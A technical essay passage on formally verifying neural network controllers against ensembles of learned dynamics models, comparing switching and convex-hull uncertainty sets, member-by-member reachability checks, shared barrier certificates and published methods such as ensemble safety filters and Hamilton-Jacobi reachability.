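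Computing the joint spectral radius is hard in general. *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices* reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to a guaranteed accuracy, even for matrices of zeros and ones. Blondel and Nesterov note that whether it is at most 1 is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every set of matrices. They instead approximate it to a fixed, coarser accuracy with a moderate amount of computation. For $M$ matrices of size $n$, they build one matrix of size below $n^2$ whose spectral radius gives the answer to within a factor of $\sqrt M$. Further rounds tighten the factor but require much larger matrices. The problem is easy for some families. For symmetric matrices, the joint spectral radius is the largest of the members' own spectral radii, so checking the stability of each member separately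 also covers switching. The same holds when the state is a single number, because the growth factor of a sequence is then the product of the members' factors. This is why the one-dimensional ensemble in the previous section, with learned coefficients from 1.1 to 1.9, does not show the problem with switching.

Linear theory can also cover neural closed loops, which are nonlinear. Suppose $g(0) = 0$ and the matrix of partial derivatives of $g$ always lies in the convex hull of some finite set of matrices. Then $g(x) = G(x)\,x$, where $G(x)$ is the average of those derivatives along the straight line from 0 to $x$ and so lies in the same hull. Every run of $g$ is therefore a run of the blended linear system, and the neural loop converges to zero if the joint spectral radius of the set is below 1. The blended system also has many runs that $g$ never makes, so this condition can fail even when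 the neural loop converges.

### Where switching and blending part company

A growth factor describes the long run, but a safety proof has to cover every step. If the 2 in $A_1$ were a 4, the spectral radius would still be 0.5, yet the first step would take $(1,1)$ to $(4.5, 0.5)$, outside the safe set. Shorten and colleagues note that in discrete time the switching set is exponentially stable exactly when the hull is, but that passing to the hull significantly enlarges the set of possible runs. After one step from $(1,1)$, switching reaches two points and the hull reaches the whole segment between them.

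For linear members, this enlargement does not change whether the system is safe if the safe set is convex, such as a box of allowed states. The expansion above shows that every state the hull reaches at step $k$ is a weighted average of states that switching reaches at step $k$. If all of those states lie in the safe set, so do their averages.

Networks are nonlinear, and there the argument breaks down. Take a bump function $b(x) = \max(0, 1 - 2|x|)$, which a network can build from three ReLU neurons. It equals 1 at zero and vanishes once $|x|$ reaches 0.5. Let the two members be

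$$g_1(x) = 1 + 4b(x), \qquad g_2(x) = -1 + 4b(x),$$

and let the safe set be $|x| \le 2$. From any safe start with $|x| \ge 0.5$, member 1 goes to 1 and stays there, member 2 goes to −1 and stays there, and every switching run jumps between 1 and −1 for ever. All of them are safe. The average plant is $4b(x)$. It goes to 0 at the first step and to 4 at the second. Here even a proof that covers all $M^K$ sequences of members would say nothing about the plant halfway between them, because the danger sits at a state that only a blend can reach.

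The gap between switching among members and blending them depends on how far the state can move in one step. In continuous time the members give velocities, and a linear differential inclusion requires the velocity $\dot x$ to equal $Ax$ for some matrix $A$ in a given set. Shorten and colleagues state that allowing blends of the matrices then adds only limit points, so by switching fast enough, a switching run can get as close as desired to any state a blended run reaches. Rapid alternation between two velocities has nearly the same effect as their average. The same holds approximately for a sampled loop. If each member predicts $x + \Delta t\, v_i(x)$ with a smooth $v_i$, then two alternating steps differ from two average steps by a term of order $\Delta t^2$, and over a fixed stretch of time the differences add up to something of order $\Delta t$. The cart-pole simulations of Shahid and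 colleagues use steps of 0.01 seconds, and those of Chua and colleagues use 0.02. At such short steps the switching set is probably a fair stand-in for the hull, but it may be a poor one for a model that predicts half a second ahead or includes impacts.

### When the larger sets are too pessimistic

The hull is the most cautious choice because it contains the other sets, but verifying against it can reject controllers that would work. If the coupling of 2 in the two-matrix example is replaced by a number $c$, the average plant has a largest eigenvalue of $0.5 + c/2$, the highest of any blend with constant weights, so all constant blends are stable when $c < 1$. The joint spectral radius is $(c + \sqrt{1+c^2})/2$, which is below 1 only when $c < 0.75$. At $c = 0.9$, the state shrinks by at least 5% per step in the long run under every constant blend, but grows by 12% per step when the plant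 alternates between the two matrices.

An engineer with $c = 0.9$ has to decide what kind of uncertainty the ensemble represents. If the members differ only in one physical constant, such as the friction coefficient, the true plant has constant weights. The alternating run is then an artifact of the set, and a verifier that covers the hull will reject a stable loop. If the members are networks whose errors vary from region to region, the weights can change along the run, and the alternating run is a real possibility. Deep ensembles look more like the second case because each member can be wrong in different places, so the hull is the safer default for them.

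An intermediate assumption limits how quickly the plant may switch from one member's behavior to another's. Shorten and colleagues describe the dwell-time problem of finding how long a switched system must stay in each mode to remain stable. With the original coupling of 2, alternating members every four steps still produces growth of about 0.8% per eight-step cycle. If each member governs at least five steps at a time, every such block shrinks the length of the state by more than a third, and a state starting from $(1,1)$ never leaves the safe set, however the blocks are arranged. A plant that moves slowly between regions might justify this assumption, but the engineer needs evidence about the plant that the ensemble does not provide.

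## Checking the controller against each member separately

In the fixed-member set, one member governs the whole run, so the engineer can verify the controller against each of the $M$ members separately. Each check is an ordinary verification problem with a single known plant. If all $M$ checks succeed, the controller is safe on any plant that behaves like one of the members from start to finish, but the result does not extend to a plant that lies between the members.

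### One network per member

The closed loop $g_i(x) = f_i(x, \pi(x))$ is a single network. The state enters it both directly and through the controller, and the verifier has to track these two paths together. The crude interval calculation in the earlier example did not do this.

A run of $k$ steps is this network applied $k$ times, written $g_i^k$. To verify it, the engineer unrolls the loop: $k$ copies of the network in a row, each feeding the next. The property to prove is

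$$g_i^k(x) \notin U \quad \text{for every } x \in X_0 \text{ and every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Checking only the last step would miss earlier collisions, since a drone that clips an obstacle at step 20 may be in a safe place at step 50.

The unrolled network gets deep quickly. The plant networks of Wu and colleagues have only two ReLU layers of 6 to 16 neurons each, but with a controller of two hidden layers, unrolling 50 steps would still produce 200 layers.

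A verifier can bound this deep network as a whole. Using the same paired lines as before, it works back from the state at step $k$ to the starting state to get linear bounds on $x_k$ in terms of $x_0$. Where these bounds are too loose, it splits the starting region (branch and bound). This method tracks how each step depends on the ones before, but its time and memory use grow with depth.

Set propagation takes less computation. The verifier bounds the states after one step, then uses that set as the input for the next step, so it only handles one copy of the network at a time. The bounds can become much too loose, depending on the shape of the set it passes on. Suppose the closed loop rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at every step and shrinks it by 10%, starting from the square $|x_1| \le 1$, $|x_2| \le 1$. After eight steps the state has turned full circle, and the true set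 is a square of half-width 0.43. A verifier that draws a new upright box around the set after every step inflates it by $\sqrt2$ each time, because the box around a tilted square is bigger than the square. After eight steps its box has a half-width of 6.9, which is 16 times too wide. This loop is linear, so the boxes cause all of the error.

Working tools fall between these two methods. Wu and colleagues cut the horizon into blocks, unroll within each block, and pass a box from one block to the next. For a 20-step horizon on their lane-following task, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training on one region from 185.5 seconds to 24.8. For a 5-step horizon, it made almost no difference (9.6 seconds against 9.4).

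Shen and Chou pass on a linear function of the starting state plus an interval for the accumulated error, instead of just a box. This would lose nothing in the 45-degree example. They tested the method over 10 steps on a plant network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons and random weights. It ran about 100 times faster than bounding all the steps jointly, and the resulting sets were only slightly larger. The discrete-time version they tested takes a planned sequence of inputs, though they say it extends to neural controllers. Their continuous-time version allows networks for both plant and controller.

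### Proved, refuted or undecided

Each of the $M$ problems ends with a proof, a counterexample or no decision. One counterexample disproves the claim that the controller is safe against every member. If there is no counterexample but at least one problem remains undecided, the claim is undecided too.

Verifiers differ greatly in how often they fail to decide. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools tried 12 benchmark problems with neural controllers on the same hardware. The plants in these benchmarks are known equations, not networks, so the results are only a guide to how the tools would do on learned plants. The table shows some results for three of the tools.

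| Closed loop | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller, tighter limits | counterexample, 5.6 s | counterexample, 1.2 s | counterexample, 0.4 s |
| Quadrotor with 12 states | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | undecided |
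| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |

An undecided result gives very little information about the controller. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor safe from the full starting set, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It succeeded once the starting range of each uncertain coordinate was 100 times narrower. The engineer can also split the region into smaller pieces or try another tool, but she cannot count four proofs and one undecided result as a pass against all five members.

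A counterexample is much firmer, because it is a concrete starting state whose run breaks the rule. Rounding errors can still spoil a simulation, so CORA rechecks a violating run with reachable sets. A counterexample is also specific to the exact version of the loop being checked. A fourth tool, immrax, refuted a single-pendulum benchmark that the other three proved. It models a controller that acts continuously, while the benchmark's controller updates at fixed intervals.

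### The certified starting set

A verifier that works piece by piece usually certifies part of the starting region. Call that part $C_i$ for member $i$: the starting states from which it has proved $K$ safe steps against $f_i$. The engineer does not know which member the plant resembles, so she can rely only on the states that every member's check certified,

$$C = C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_M.$$

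Suppose each of five members leaves 5% of the region uncertified. $C$ covers 95% of the region if it is the same 5% each time, and 75% if the five uncertified patches do not overlap. If each member were certified on only 57.1% of the region, the share Wu and colleagues certified for one drone controller, two members might have only 14.2% in common, and three might have nothing in common.

Wu and colleagues divide the starting states among several controllers, which complicates checking each member separately. On a drone with 12 states, one controller covered 74.7% of the region and the collection covered all of it. With an ensemble, the choice of controller still has to depend on the starting state alone. If controller A is safe only against member 1 and controller B only against member 2, each member has a controller that works, but the engineer has no way to choose between them. A starting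 state is certified only if a single controller passes the check against every member from that state.

### What the check costs and where it stops

The total computation grows linearly with $M$ because each member is a separate problem. The problems can run in parallel, and a counterexample on the first member ends the check early. Still, if five learned quadrotors were each as hard as the benchmark one, CROWN-Reach would need nearly five hours on one machine.

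Within each problem, the horizon is usually the first limit. Wu and colleagues verified horizons of 80 and 50 steps for plants with 3 to 6 state variables, but only 15 steps for a drone with 12, which is 0.3 seconds of flight at 0.02 seconds per step. Shen and Chou measured how loose their certified sets become as the horizon grows fivefold by comparing each set's volume with that of a set built from samples. For a learned quadrotor model under planned inputs, the median ratio rose from 1.3 to 1.9. In continuous time with a neural controller, it rose from 1.9 to 18.6, excluding the 42% of runs whose sets became infinite. Cutting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the 18.6 to 6.2 and the 42% to 24%.

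In the competition's cart-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. CORA verified the benchmark only after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools struggle with this benchmark because of its high control frequency.

Network size matters too. The competition's controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the organisers describe these networks as fairly simple. The effect of size also depends on training. In the navigation rows of the table, CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one, although both have the same architecture.

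Extra state variables make verification harder mainly by multiplying the pieces that cutting produces. Halving the range of each of 12 coordinates gives 4,096 pieces, and cutting each range into ten gives a trillion. Verifiers therefore cut selectively. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces on the quadrotor and cut only four coordinates, while Wu and colleagues preferred to cut position and angle because their safety rules concern those. Good set representations can delay the need to cut. Shen and Chou bounded a swarm of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, over 100 steps in 0.2 seconds, and their sets were on average 1.37 times as large as the sampled ones in the position coordinates. But they do not describe the swarm model as a learned network, so the result is better evidence about dimension than about neural plants. None of these experiments combines many state variables, a large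 learned plant and a long horizon.

### A worked case: one tube per member

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest published example of the member-by-member approach, though it checks single actions while a robot is learning instead of checking a finished controller. A safety filter sits between the learning controller and the plant. At each step the controller proposes an input $u_t$. The filter plans $N$ inputs $v_0, \dots, v_{N-1}$, keeping $v_0$ as close to $u_t$ as safety allows, and applies $v_0$.

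To judge a plan, the filter predicts a tube for each ensemble member, a sequence of ellipsoids $E_0^{(i)}, \dots, E_N^{(i)}$ meant to contain the plant's future states. With $X$ for the allowed states, $T$ for a terminal set from which a simple backup controller can keep the plant safe, and all inputs within their limits, the problem is

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|u_t - v_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_k^{(i)} \subseteq X, \quad E_N^{(i)} \subseteq T \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } i.$$

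The filter allows an action only if every tube satisfies the constraints. If no plan satisfies them, the plant follows the rest of the last plan that did, which was due to end in $T$.

Each member is a network that predicts a mean and a covariance for the next state. The tube starts as a single point, the current state, and its centre follows the predicted means. At each step, the tube's ellipsoid first stretches or shrinks according to the loop's derivative at the centre, then grows by the predicted uncertainty. In one dimension the half-width is $r_{k+1} = |F|\,r_k + s$, where $F$ is the derivative and $s$ the uncertainty. If the plant multiplies errors by 1.2 and $s = 0.1$, the half-width after five steps is 0.74. The plan therefore includes feedback that pulls the plant back towards the centre. If the feedback reduces $F$ to 0.2, the half-width never exceeds 0.125.

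Gronauer and colleagues argue that the filter keeps the plant safe under four assumptions: a safe backup controller exists; the starting states and the terminal set lie within the region where it works; disturbances are bounded and the dynamics change no faster than some fixed rate; and the ensemble captures the plant. The last assumption means that at every step of the plan, the true state lies in at least one member's ellipsoid, though not necessarily the same member's each time. A state between the tubes is also acceptable, because the allowed set is convex. But these conditions concern the true trajectory, and a plant whose dynamics lie between the members' can still produce a trajectory outside their tubes, as the average of the two matrices did earlier.

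They call the capture assumption very strong, since a model is only a good approximation where there is data.

The tubes are not sound bounds even for the members themselves. The method approximates each network by its derivative at the tube's centre and does not bound the error further out. For example, suppose a member predicts $x^2$ and the tube is centred on zero. The derivative there is zero, so the method predicts no spread from the previous ellipsoid, although states between −0.5 and 0.5 actually land between 0 and 0.25. The paired lines of α,β-CROWN do not have this problem. The uncertainty term is also weak, because the equations use the covariance directly to set the ellipsoid's size, which gives a radius of one standard deviation. If the noise were exactly Gaussian, a two-dimensional state would fall inside that ellipsoid only 39% of the time. Each tube also assumes feedback towards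 its own centre, but the real controller can follow only one centre at a time.

The evidence for the filter is therefore experimental. Gronauer and colleagues used $M = 5$ on four simulated tasks: a pendulum with 2 state variables, a cart-pole with 4, a two-joint arm with 8 and a drone with 12. Each task began with 8,000 steps of data from a safe but poor controller, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 steps per second. Their filter led to significantly fewer violations over training than five existing safe-learning methods, except on the drone, where one method came close. The filter's final reward was slightly below that of the best-performing existing method.

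Violations fell as the ensemble grew, as expected if each extra member adds constraints. This experiment covered only the pendulum, with one, three and five members, and the results were averaged over 54 combinations of settings with five trials each. Adding a rough physics model to each member, with parameters 20% off their true values, had a larger effect. It cut violations by about a factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone.

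The solver failed to find a plan on 0 to 2% of steps, except on the arm, where it failed on about 39% in the worst case. After $N$ failures in a row, the filter turns its hard constraints into penalties, so the original guarantee does not apply while they remain penalties.

Computation was slow. On the pendulum, one solve took 89 milliseconds with one member, 872 with five and 1,943 with ten. The authors describe the growth as linear in $M$, which is roughly true between five and ten members. A plant that needs 50 decisions per second allows 20 milliseconds for each. Widening the networks slowed the solves even more. At 100 neurons per layer each solve took 26 seconds, so the authors used at most 20 neurons per layer.

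### The veto problem

If every member must pass, a single member can cause a good controller to fail verification. Gronauer and colleagues note that a member that deviates from the rest imposes wrong constraints, which leaves fewer available actions and can lower the reward. They rank this as the mildest of their method's limitations. That seems fair for a filter, which can often substitute a nearby action, but a finished controller that violates one member's wrong constraint fails verification.

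Suppose the earlier one-dimensional plant has a true coefficient of 1.25 and the controller is $u = -x$. Four members have learned 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and the fifth, after a bad training run, has learned 2.3. The controller shrinks the true plant's state to a quarter of its value at each step, but the fifth member predicts that the state grows by 30%, so the controller fails the check.

Adding members to the ensemble makes a good controller more likely to fail verification against at least one of them. If each check independently had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good controller, the controller would pass every check 77% of the time with five members, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. Real members share data and architecture, so their mistakes probably overlap and the pass rate would fall more slowly.

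Dropping the outlier is risky because the same ensemble could come from a plant whose true coefficient is 2.3. The outlier would then be the only correct member, and the controller would be dangerous. An ensemble is meant to show where the data leave the plant undetermined, which is a reason to keep the outlier. Engineers who remove members because the controller fails on them are choosing models to get the verdict they want, and any controller will pass if they remove enough of them.

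A member that the controller fails against should be dropped only on evidence from outside the verification. A member that predicts recorded motion badly, on data that no member saw in training, is a poor candidate for the plant whether or not the controller passes against it. The engineer should therefore fix an error threshold before running the verifier and apply it to all members, including those that pass. A member that fits the recordings as well as the others should stay, even if the controller fails against it. Often its predictions will be wrong only in a region with no recordings, where no test can reject it. The engineer should then either collect data there or shrink the starting set until no run enters that region.

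A member can also block a controller because the verifier's result is inconclusive. Dropping the member would be wrong, since an inconclusive result does not suggest that its predictions are bad. Shen and Chou train plant models with an added penalty on the size of their reachable sets, and report much tighter sets with a slight loss of accuracy. One risk is that the penalty smooths away a sharp feature of the real plant, such as the moment a robot touches an object.

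### Reading a counterexample

A counterexample consists of a member and a starting state, and replaying it gives every state and input in the run. The engineer can start the other members from the same state. If most of them fail too, the fault is probably in the controller, and the state belongs in its next round of training. Wu and colleagues do something similar for a single plant model, feeding the regions they could not verify, and those that came close to failing, back into training.

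If the controller fails against only one member, it helps to find the step where that member's run diverges from the others. Existing recordings near that state and input may show which prediction is right. If there are none, the engineer can bring the real plant to that state, apply that input for one step and record the result. One measurement can show which prediction is right because the members disagree there, and taking it is much less risky than reproducing the whole run, provided the state is safe to visit. She then adds the measurement to the data, retrains every member and repeats all $M$ checks, because the earlier proofs apply only to the old networks.

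A single counterexample does not show how common failure is. In the competition's double-pendulum problem, CROWN-Reach found a counterexample for the "more robust" controller at the corner of the starting set where all four coordinates are at their maximum. The rest of the set might be nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe. To find out, the engineer has to keep splitting the set and verify the remaining pieces.

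## Checking the controller against the worst combination of members

A controller that passes all $M$ separate checks can still fail on a plant that resembles different members in different regions. To cover such a plant, the proof must hold even if the dynamics switch between members, or blend them, at every step of the run.

### One set for every sequence

There are $M^K$ sequences of members, but the verifier doesn't have to list them. It keeps a single set of possible states, starting from $S_0 = X_0$, and at each step sends that set through every member:

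$$S_{k+1} = \bigcup_{i=1}^{M} g_i(S_k).$$

If the plant's state is in $S_k$, its next state is in $S_{k+1}$, whichever member governs that step. By induction, $S_k$ contains every state reachable under any sequence of $k$ members. If none of the sets up to $S_K$ intersects $U$, every switching run is safe through step $K$. With five members and 50 steps, this check requires 250 one-step images, the same number as checking each member separately by propagating sets step by step.

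The count stays this low only if the verifier merges the images after each step. Otherwise there would be 5 images after one step, 25 after two and 125 after three, one for each sequence of members. The verifier therefore encloses the union in one simple shape, such as a box, which usually includes some states that no member can reach.

For the hull, the next set must contain every weighted average of the members' predictions at each state. The convex hull of the union, $\mathrm{conv}\big(\bigcup_i g_i(S_k)\big)$, contains them all, but it is larger than necessary because it also averages predictions that start from different states. Any convex shape that encloses the union also contains this hull, so a verifier that uses such a shape covers blending without extra computation. If the shape is an axis-aligned box, it covers the box behaviours too.

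The enclosure can cause a false alarm, as the two bump-shaped members from earlier show. Their safe switching runs visit only 1 and −1, but an interval containing both points also contains 0, which member 1 sends to 5. A verifier that works with intervals therefore cannot prove the switching set safe. For the hull, the same alarm is correct, because the average plant does leave the safe set from 0.

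Propagating one set also discards information that the fixed-member check keeps. The set $S_k$ records where the plant may be but not which member brought it there, so every member is possible again at the next step, even if the real plant never changes. Consider a loop whose controller overcorrects,

$$x_{k+1} = -0.8\,x_k + w,$$

where $w$ is a constant push. One member has learned $w = 1$ and the other $w = -1$. From zero, the first member's run goes to 1, 0.2 and 0.84 and settles near 0.56. The second member's run is its mirror image, so neither ever passes 1 in size. Under switching, the push can reverse each time the controller overcorrects. The state then goes to 1, −1.8, 2.44, −2.95 and 3.36, and its size approaches 5. With a safe limit of $|x| \le 3$, the controller passes both separate checks and fails the switching check at step 5. If the push comes from a tilted floor, it cannot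 reverse at every step, and the check has rejected a good controller. If it comes from gusts of wind, the failure could really happen.

### When checking each member is enough

A one-step argument can replace the propagation and avoids enclosures that grow with the horizon. Suppose a single set $C$ of safe states is invariant for every member, so that $g_i(C) \subseteq C$ for all $i$. Then a run that starts in $C$ stays in $C$ at every step, whichever member governs each step. The verifier therefore has to solve only $M$ one-step problems, one per member, to prove safety under any switching for all time.

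The hull also requires $C$ to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points. For any state $x$ in $C$, the predictions $g_1(x), \dots, g_M(x)$ all lie in $C$, so every weighted average of them does too, even if the weights change from step to step. If $C$ is an upright box, the same check also covers the box behaviours, because each coordinate of the next state lies between two values that the box already allows.

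Convexity matters because a discrete step can jump into a gap in the set. In the bump example, both members leave the set $0.5 \le |x| \le 2$ invariant, since they send all of its states to 1 or −1. But the average plant jumps from this set into the gap in its middle.

Separate invariant sets, one per member, prove much less than a shared one. In the overcorrecting loop, the interval $[0,1]$ is invariant for the member with $w = 1$, and $[-1,0]$ is invariant for the member with $w = -1$. The intervals share only the starting state 0, and either member moves the state away from 0 at the first step. Their union $[-1,1]$ isn't invariant for both members, because the first sends −1 to 1.8. An interval $[-r,r]$ is invariant for both only if $0.8r + 1 \le r$, which requires $r \ge 5$. With a safe limit of 3, each member therefore has its own proof of safety for all time, but no interval within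 the limit is invariant for both. The two-matrix example fails for the same reason.

With a barrier certificate, the requirement is a single function $h$ that works for every member:

$$h(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \min_i h(g_i(x)) \ge 0.$$

This check covers switching between members. It also covers convex combinations of their predictions if the set $h \ge 0$ is convex, but in many tasks that set can't be convex. For example, a drone that has to fly around a pillar needs a set of safe positions with a hole in it. In such cases, the engineer can give the verifier the weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_M$ as extra inputs, as Li and colleagues do with disturbances, and check $h\big(\sum_i \lambda_i g_i(x)\big) \ge 0$. With five members, this adds four dimensions to the search, since the weights must sum to one.

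A cheaper route is to ask every member for a small margin. Let $y_i = g_i(x)$ be the predictions at a state, $\bar y$ any blend of them, and $D$ the largest distance between two of them. Suppose the gradient of $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

$$h(y_i) \le h(\bar y) + \nabla h(\bar y)\cdot(y_i - \bar y) + \tfrac{L}{2}\|y_i - \bar y\|^2 .$$

Averaging over $i$ with the blend's weights cancels the middle term, because the weighted deviations from $\bar y$ sum to zero. The averaged squared distance is at most $D^2/2$, so

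$$h(\bar y) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i h(y_i) - \tfrac{L D^2}{4}.$$

It is therefore enough for every member to satisfy $h(g_i(x)) \ge LD^2/4$. With $L = 1$ and predictions within 0.1 of each other, the margin is 0.0025. The rule requires a smooth $h$, which excludes a plain ReLU network, and the margin becomes large where the members disagree widely.

A shared Lyapunov function (a measure of distance from the target, like the $V$ that Li and colleagues use) also covers blending if it is convex. If $V(g_i(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$ for every member, then

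$$V\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i g_i(x)\Big) \le \sum_i \lambda_i V(g_i(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x),$$

where the first inequality is the definition of a convex function. *SOS-Convex Lyapunov Functions and Stability of Difference Inclusions* (2018) uses this to prove stability of the whole hull from its corner systems, even when those are nonlinear. For linear members, a shared convex function always exists when the switched system is stable, and it can be a norm. If the coupling of 2 in the two-matrix example were 0.5, for instance, ordinary length would do. Each matrix then shortens every vector by at least 19%, so every blend does as well. For nonlinear members, the engineer has to look for such a function and may not find one.

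### Continuous time needs no convexity

In continuous time each member predicts a velocity $f_i(x, \pi(x))$, and the barrier condition limits how fast $h$ may fall along it. Suppose the condition holds for every member with the same $h$ and $\alpha$. For any blend of the velocities,

$$\nabla h \cdot \sum_i \lambda_i f_i \;=\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla h \cdot f_i \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,(-\alpha h) \;=\; -\alpha h .$$

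The condition is linear in the velocity, so if every member satisfies it, every blend does too, whatever the shape of the safe set. A plant that moves continuously can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, where every member's velocity points inward or along it, and so does any average of them. The discrete margin is consistent with this because, as the time step shrinks, the distance $D$ between predictions shrinks in proportion and the margin shrinks with its square. The margin therefore becomes negligible next to the change in $h$ over one step.

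*Invariance-like results for Nonautonomous Switched Systems* (2016) proves that a common Lyapunov function for a family of systems is also a Lyapunov function for their convex combinations. It extends the result to functions with kinks, such as those a ReLU network computes.

Because the safety condition is linear in the unknown part of the motion, roboticists can check it at a small number of points. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019) represents the unknown part as the convex hull of a few points and evaluates the condition only at those points, which is fast enough to choose safe inputs in real time. If each uncertain entry has its own interval instead, the number of points doubles with every entry. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) gives 64 constraints for a two-wheeled robot with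 three state variables and two inputs, one for each corner of a box with six uncertain entries. The convex hull of five ensemble members would need five constraints, one per member.

When the input is already fixed, the engineer doesn't need to check the corners, because the worst value in each interval is its lower end if $h$ rises along that coordinate and its upper end if $h$ falls. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (Buch, Liao and Seiler, 2021) derives a similar formula for an actuator that distorts its commands by a bounded amount.

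A digital controller complicates the argument because it holds each input until the next update. Between updates, the plant follows $f_i(x, \pi(x_k))$, where $x_k$ is the state at the last update. The condition is still linear in the velocity, so checking each member still covers the hull. However, the verifier has to check every pair of an old state $x_k$ and a current state $x$ that the plant can reach from it before the next update.

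### Training a barrier against five members

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) presents a learning method with the shared-barrier condition at its core. The controller improves by trial and error on a plant with unknown dynamics, and the plant should never enter an unsafe state, even during learning. The method requires a function $h$ that is non-negative at the starting state and negative on every unsafe state. Wherever $h(x) \ge 0$, $h$ must also be non-negative at the worst next state in a confidence region, a set of predictions that should contain the true next state. If the region always contains the true next state, the induction from the previous sections applies and the plant never leaves the set $h \ge 0$.

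Luo and Ma build the confidence region from an ensemble of five networks. Each network predicts a mean and a variance, but the region contains only the five means. The condition is $\min_i h(\mu_i(x, \pi(x))) \ge 0$, which is the shared certificate for the switching set. A plant halfway between two members lies outside the region, and training does not keep the set $h \ge 0$ convex, so the condition is not guaranteed to hold on the hull. Luo and Ma call the region a coarse approximation and describe theoretically well-calibrated dynamics models as a challenging open question.

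They build the first two requirements into the formula for $h$:

$$h(x) = 1 - \mathrm{Softplus}\big(q(x) - q(x_0)\big) - B(x).$$

Here $q$ is a network, $\mathrm{Softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$ is always positive, and $B$ is a penalty that is about 0 on safe states and above 1 on unsafe ones. At the starting state $x_0$ the formula gives $1 - \log 2 \approx 0.31$. On any state where $B$ is at least 1, $h$ is negative whatever the network's weights. (The penalty formula in their appendix reaches 1 only 1% past the safety limit, so the guarantee skips a thin strip of unsafe states.)

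Training has to supply the remaining requirement. It solves a problem with two opposing parts,

$$\min_{q}\;\; \max_{x:\,h(x) \ge 0}\;\; \max_i\; -h\big(\mu_i(x, \pi(x))\big).$$

The inner part searches for states from which some member predicts an exit, and the outer part changes $q$ to remove them. The search keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them by a random walk that drifts towards larger violations. The randomness spreads the candidates over many regions with violations instead of letting them collect in one. Each round starts from the previous round's candidates, since $h$ changes little in a single update. The controller then trains on the same candidates to keep all five predictions inside the set.

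While it collects data, the method tries 100 noisy inputs at each step and applies one only if all five members predict that the next state stays inside the certified set. If none qualifies, the certified controller takes over. The new data improve the members, their predictions move closer together, and the certified set grows.

Luo and Ma tested the method on two pendulum tasks with 2 state variables and two cart-pole tasks with 4. In three of the four tasks, the best reward lies close to the safety limit. In one cart-pole task, for example, the controller earns more for swinging the pole further, as long as the angle stays under 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees). Over four runs per task, their method had no violations in training. The four comparison methods had many, and on the pendulum they needed at least 80 unsafe runs. The choice of barrier seems to matter, because a variant with a hand-written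 barrier had many violations and low rewards. Safety reduced the reward somewhat, since an algorithm that only penalizes violations earned more on both cart-pole tasks. The method was also given a safe initial controller and, on the cart-pole, 500 recorded safe runs.

Luo and Ma say in a footnote that their "goal is not to provide end-to-end formal guarantees of safety". Their search can miss a violating state, and the mean predictions of all five ensemble members can be wrong. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN could in principle rule out missed violations by checking the trained $h$ against each member over the whole set. That would be hard, because each member has four hidden layers of 400 neurons, far more than the plant networks that Wu and colleagues verified. Luo and Ma also found that accurate models became harder to learn as the number of state variables grew, even on states like those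 in the training data.

### A game against a three-deviation box

*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) covers a much larger set of plants than the five means. It treats safety as a continuous-time game between a controller that tries to stay away from the unsafe states and an opponent that chooses the model's error at every moment. The payoff is the smallest distance to the unsafe set during the run. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the payoff from every state when both sides play optimally. The robust safe set consists of the states where this payoff is positive, and the same calculation yields a controller that achieves that payoff.

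Their plant has the form $\dot x = f_1(x) + f_2(x)u$, so the input acts linearly. Five networks each predict $f_1$ and $f_2$. The opponent may shift every entry of the mean prediction by up to three of the ensemble's standard deviations at that state. The game reduces at each state to

$$\max_u \min_{d_1, d_2}\; \nabla V \cdot \big(\bar f_1 + d_1 + (\bar f_2 + d_2)u\big),$$

where $V$ is the value and $d_1$, $d_2$ are the errors. The opponent's best choice follows from the signs of $\nabla V$ and $u$, and Wang and colleagues also derive a closed formula for the best input. To check an existing neural controller instead, an engineer would replace the maximum over $u$ with $\pi(x)$ and leave the opponent as it is.

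Their lemma guarantees that if the true $f_1$ and $f_2$ lie inside the boxes around the mean prediction at every state, then the robust safe set is contained in the true one. The lemma gives the engineer no way to tell whether this condition holds.

For five members the box always contains the whole hull. This follows from the limit of $\sqrt{M-1}$ standard deviations given earlier, which has a short proof. Take one entry of the predictions, and let one member deviate from the mean by $a$. The other $M-1$ deviations must sum to $-a$, and the smallest possible sum of their squares, $a^2/(M-1)$, occurs when they are all equal. With standard deviation $\sigma$,

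$$M\sigma^2 \ge a^2 + \frac{a^2}{M-1} = \frac{M a^2}{M-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |a| \le \sigma\sqrt{M-1}.$$

All five members lie inside the three-deviation box, and so does every blend of them, because a box is convex. The box always contains every member for ensembles of up to ten. With twenty, a lone outlier could be 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, outside the box.

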